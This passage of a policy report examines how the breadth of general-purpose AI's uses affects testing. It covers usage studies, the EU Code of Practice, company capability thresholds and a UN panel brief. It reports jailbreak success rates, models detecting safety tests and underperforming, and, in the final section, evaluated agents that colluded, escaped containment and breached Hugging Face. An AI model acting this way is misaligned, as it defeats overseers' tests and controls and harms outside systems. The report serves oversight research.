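### Measuring use after release

A developer can also wait until a product is on the market and count what people do with it, which can supply the share of each use, the missing term in the formula for total risk. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) did this for ChatGPT's consumer product in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classifying messages with software so that no researcher had to read them. Three topics made up nearly 80% of conversations. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, which describes a random sample of 1.58 million messages, the shares were 28.3% for practical guidance,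 28.1% for writing and 21.3% for seeking information. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also divides use by purpose. Users asked for something such as advice or information in 49% of messages, gave the model a task such as drafting or programming in 40%, and did neither in 11%, for instance in personal reflection or play.

These studies weaken the argument from breadth as it applies to ordinary use. A tester who knows how much use each topic accounts for can concentrate on the most common topics and weight the results accordingly. But the categories are far too broad for estimating risk, since "seeking information" includes both trivia questions and questions about voting.

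Rare uses may not appear in the sample. If a use makes up a share *s* of all messages, the chance that 1.58 million random messages include no example of it is (1 − s)^1,580,000, which is 5% when *s* is about 1 in 527,000. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time. Even if each of them had sent only one message a week, a use that rare would have occurred about 1,300 times a week. Missing it wouldn't matter if the use were harmless, but it might if people were getting help with a weapon.

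Developers of closed models can search all their traffic for a particular danger rather than rely on a sample. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than building safety into a model, because an analyst can look at everything an account has done instead of judging one request at a time. But developers must describe what they are looking for, so the search is better at finding more cases of a known hazard than at finding a new one. Developers also cannot search this way when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.

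The way people use these systems also changes. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that use of its Claude chatbot had become more varied since November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in the three months to February 2026.

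Agents make even an up-to-date count less informative. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) observes that most use of Claude a year earlier was conversational, but that sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks the model carried out as an agent. Chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people were using AI, and the company had to change its methods. The topic of a request to an agent is a poor guide to the risk, which also depends on the files, accounts and websites the agent accesses.

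## What governments, companies and later reports did with the argument

Governments welcomed the International AI Safety Report but almost never repeated its point that a technology with so many uses is difficult to test. The UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, which announced the interim version on 17 May 2024, quotes the technology secretary and more than a dozen experts, some of whom had worked on the report. They call it timely, balanced and comprehensive, but none of them mentions the difficulty of testing.

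Ministers from 27 countries met in Seoul five days later. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they "note" the interim report's publication and look forward to the final version. They come close to its argument when they suggest judging a model partly by its foreseeable uses and the system around it, and ask for testing methods that account for different languages and cultures. But most of what they say about safety concerns thresholds beyond which a risk would be severe. Their examples are models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* has the same emphasis in its title. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety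 Science* (2024) goes further. Its signatories intend to use assessments such as the report "to guide and align" their policies, though they don't single out any finding.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). The United States and the UK declined to sign the closing declaration, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* summarises the declaration as a call for inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe AI. Declining to sign was not a judgement on the International AI Safety Report, since the UK continued to help run the report's secretariat.

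The United States withheld its support from the next edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the UK and the EU, nominated experts to its advisory panel, but the United States is not listed among them. Bengio confirmed that US officials had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. The US Department of Commerce, which the 2025 report had named, gave no explanation. The administration may have objected to the content or been pulling back from international bodies more broadly, as it did when it left the World Health Organization. Nothing suggests that the argument about breadth played a part.

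Australia's official page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents it as scientific information for policymakers. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the report's forewords, in which he picked out "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" commitments as practical approaches.

### Testing for a few severe harms

Those thresholds are the main practical response to the breadth of uses for general-purpose AI. Developers and regulators choose a few harms so severe that even rare cases matter, and test whether a model can contribute to them, rather than trying to list every use.

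The formula for total risk shows why this can work. Suppose, with invented figures, that one message in a billion asks for help with a biological weapon, that the model gives useful help in a tenth of those cases, and that the resulting harm is on average a billion times as bad as a wrong plot detail in a story. This use adds 0.1 to the total risk. If all the other messages were about stories and the model got 2% of them wrong, they would add only 0.02. Cutting the chance of useful help from one in ten to one in a thousand would remove 99% of the risk from weapons, whether such requests make up one message in a billion or one in a million. The developer can therefore justify the safeguard without knowing how common such requests are.

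The EU turned this approach into a detailed procedure. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code explaining how to meet them. Bengio chaired one of the working groups. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters describe the Code as voluntary and give OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model its safety chapter covers.

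The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful people believe or do.

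Signatories must also look for other risks. They start with five broad types, risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and list their own model's risks using research, incident reports and what they learn after release. They then decide which of these count as "systemic" under the AI Act. For each risk they write scenarios, test the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm, in words if they have no numbers. Some of the tests must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour.

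Signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable by defining measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and leaving a safety margin. For risks outside the four, they may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead. This resembles established risk management, except that the analysis no longer starts from one intended use.

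The chapter also requires signatories to explain to the EU's AI Office their "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used". This may be the closest thing to an official use of the argument from breadth. The full report had warned that such assumptions are hard to justify, and the Code at least makes companies write them down so that a regulator can question them.

The duty to look for other risks is limited, because a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Code mentions risks to democratic processes and lists a tendency to make things up as a possible source of risk. But a company could argue that a chatbot inventing a polling place doesn't qualify, because much weaker models also invent addresses. It would not count as harmful manipulation either, because nobody is strategically distorting anything.

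Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thought the Code could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopted it. Bengio and colleagues report that more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. Their list includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Meta.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

At the Seoul summit, 16 developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Most of these rest on if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues compare 12 frameworks as they stood in late 2025. Five of them show the range:

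| Developer | Harms covered | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | "High" requires safeguards; "Critical" halts development until stricter ones are in place |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research; cyberattacks under assessment | Numbered safety levels, each with standards for security and release |
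| Google DeepMind | Similar weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misaligned models | Critical capability levels, with earlier "alert thresholds" |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | "High" blocks release; "Critical" stops development |
| Cohere | Malicious use, and harm in ordinary use such as discrimination or insecure code | Likelihood and severity of harm in context |

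Cohere's framework is the closest to older risk management because it rates harm in context and adapts safeguards to the use. The other four frameworks mostly assess what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, from November 2025, describes how companies responded when models came near these thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. As a precaution, all three reported adding tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

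An advantage of thresholds is that the companies could act without showing that their models were dangerous or forecasting how many users would want a weapon. They treated an inconclusive result as a reason for protection, which, as in a safety case, puts the burden on the developer to show that the model is safe. However, the tests did not establish how much help the models gave. Bengio and colleagues add that it is still hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials hinders would-be attackers. The companies also judged their own results, and no established mechanism exists for checking such decisions before release.

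Added safeguards can still fail. According to the same update, attackers who could make ten attempts got round the safeguards of major models released up to July 2025 about half the time using prompt injection, meaning inputs designed to defeat a model's protections. If the attempts were independent, a safeguard that stopped about 93% of single attempts would still fail about half the time against ten, because 1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.5. These figures cover attacks in general and don't measure the extra protections against biological weapons.

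The US government also took up this kind of testing, although it withheld its support from the 2026 edition. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about cyberattacks. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House then announced a framework for evaluating advanced models but decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check which harms are on the government's list or what its thresholds are.

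### What the thresholds leave uncovered

A short list of severe harms leaves out the many smaller ones that a product with hundreds of millions of users can cause. Asking for advice or information is among the most common uses of ChatGPT, yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta set no threshold for incorrect answers. Bengio and colleagues note that company frameworks also give less coverage to unlawful surveillance and to sexual images made without the subject's consent. Such images are already a well-documented harm, so the difficulty of foreseeing uses does little to explain why they get less coverage.

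Severe harms that nobody has thought of can also go undetected, since a company can't set a threshold for an ability it isn't looking for. The open-ended tests in the EU Code are meant to help with this, but they too are only a sample. Effects that build up across society are even harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking, an effect that no single conversation would reveal. They say that layered safeguards may be less effective against such harms than against accidents and misuse.

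Unlike nuclear regulators, the companies typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. It is also hard to judge whether they follow their own frameworks. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of compliance and no standard audits.

Some developers have no such framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares company policies with the EU Code, lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Open-weight models are a further gap because anyone can download and modify them. The November 2025 update put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. If the same lag applies to biology, the safeguards that the three companies added in 2025 provided months of protection, after which an attacker could download an open-weight model and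 remove its safeguards.

### Breadth in the 2026 edition

The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, from October 2025, explained that the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year. It focused on models that reason step by step and work alone for longer, and on the problems these abilities created for biological security, cyber security and human oversight. The February 2026 edition kept this focus.

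The 2026 edition still discusses the breadth of general-purpose AI's uses but no longer treats it as a separate risk factor. The chapter on risk management sorts ten challenges into four groups: gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers keep to themselves, market failures, and slow or poorly coordinated institutions. Breadth is not one of the ten, but it comes up in two of them. In the discussion of testing, Bengio and colleagues write that the diversity of potential uses makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every failure. In discussing many industries' dependence on a few models, they say that deployment across sectors makes it hard for anyone to monitor all the applications. The second point is more useful to a regulator than the general claim of January 2025 because it connects breadth with the specific danger that one fault in a widely used model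 can cause failures in hospitals, banks and schools at the same time.

The evidence for the first point is no better than before. The example is that people can get past safety training by rewriting a harmful request in the past tense. That is a deliberate attack on an opaque model, and a product with a single use could be vulnerable to it too.

Bengio and colleagues have stronger evidence for the evaluation gap. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. The January 2025 passage on breadth lacked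 measurements like these. The studies also show that the gap can be serious within one field, so limiting a product to medicine would not close it.

The most important change concerns models that recognise tests, which the full report had raised as a possibility for advanced agents. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. OpenAI has since said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a December 2026 item on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, which collects news from other outlets.

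Capability thresholds only work if testing reveals what a model can do. A model that hides its abilities therefore threatens these thresholds more directly than a wide range of uses does. The EU Code requires signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers or deliberately underperforms. It suggests drawing out a model's abilities with methods such as further training and better prompts, though no one can yet be sure that these reveal everything the model can do.

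The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning those at the frontier of AI's capabilities, and omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 report had included. In his foreword, Bengio explains that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a new UN panel, could cover the rest.

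### The UN panel and the Hugging Face break-in

Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly appointed its 40 members, who produce an annual report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The central warning of the panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the report was the scientific starting point for a meeting of all 193 member states that the UN convened in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement is no stronger than the one in the 2024 interim International AI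 Safety Report that tests provide no quantitative guarantees.

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew on other industries in a brief about a break-in that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had escaped a supposedly secure environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report that the agents had communicated and cooperated beforehand. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel member Qinghua Lu says that "we are not starting from zero". Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage danger through incident reports, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. Lu warns that these practices "may not be enough" as agents become more capable, more autonomous and harder to monitor, and, much as Dobbe had, calls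 for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it.

This repeats the International AI Safety Report's position that older methods need adapting, but for a different reason. The announcement warns that agents may come to understand the safeguards and plan around them, and says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Lu does not mention the number of uses AI has. The concern is serious for methods borrowed from nuclear plants, whose components do not try to get around safety systems. It is more familiar in cybersecurity, whose practitioners have always dealt with intelligent opponents.

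Existing hazard lists anticipated the break-in fairly well. A year earlier, the EU Code had named both cyberattacks and loss of control, and had listed evading oversight, colluding with other AI systems and weak security around the model as possible sources of risk. Anyone who worked through the Code would have come across this hazard. But the agents did the damage during an evaluation, and readers of the Code might not have expected it there because the frameworks treat evaluations as a safeguard.

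Poor containment is the most direct explanation. According to the panel, the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Containment mattered so much because the agents were autonomous and could pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. The panel worries more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety instructions. The agents' breadth explains very little, because OpenAI had chosen the setting itself, so no unforeseen customer was involved, and agents built only to find security flaws would have been at least as able to break in.

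However, one break-in cannot show that general-purpose AI's wide range of uses is harmless. A breach at a well-known company attracts investigators, but harm from an unforeseen use would more likely be scattered across many separate conversations. Bengio and colleagues note that a lack of incident reporting already makes it hard to judge how well current practices work.
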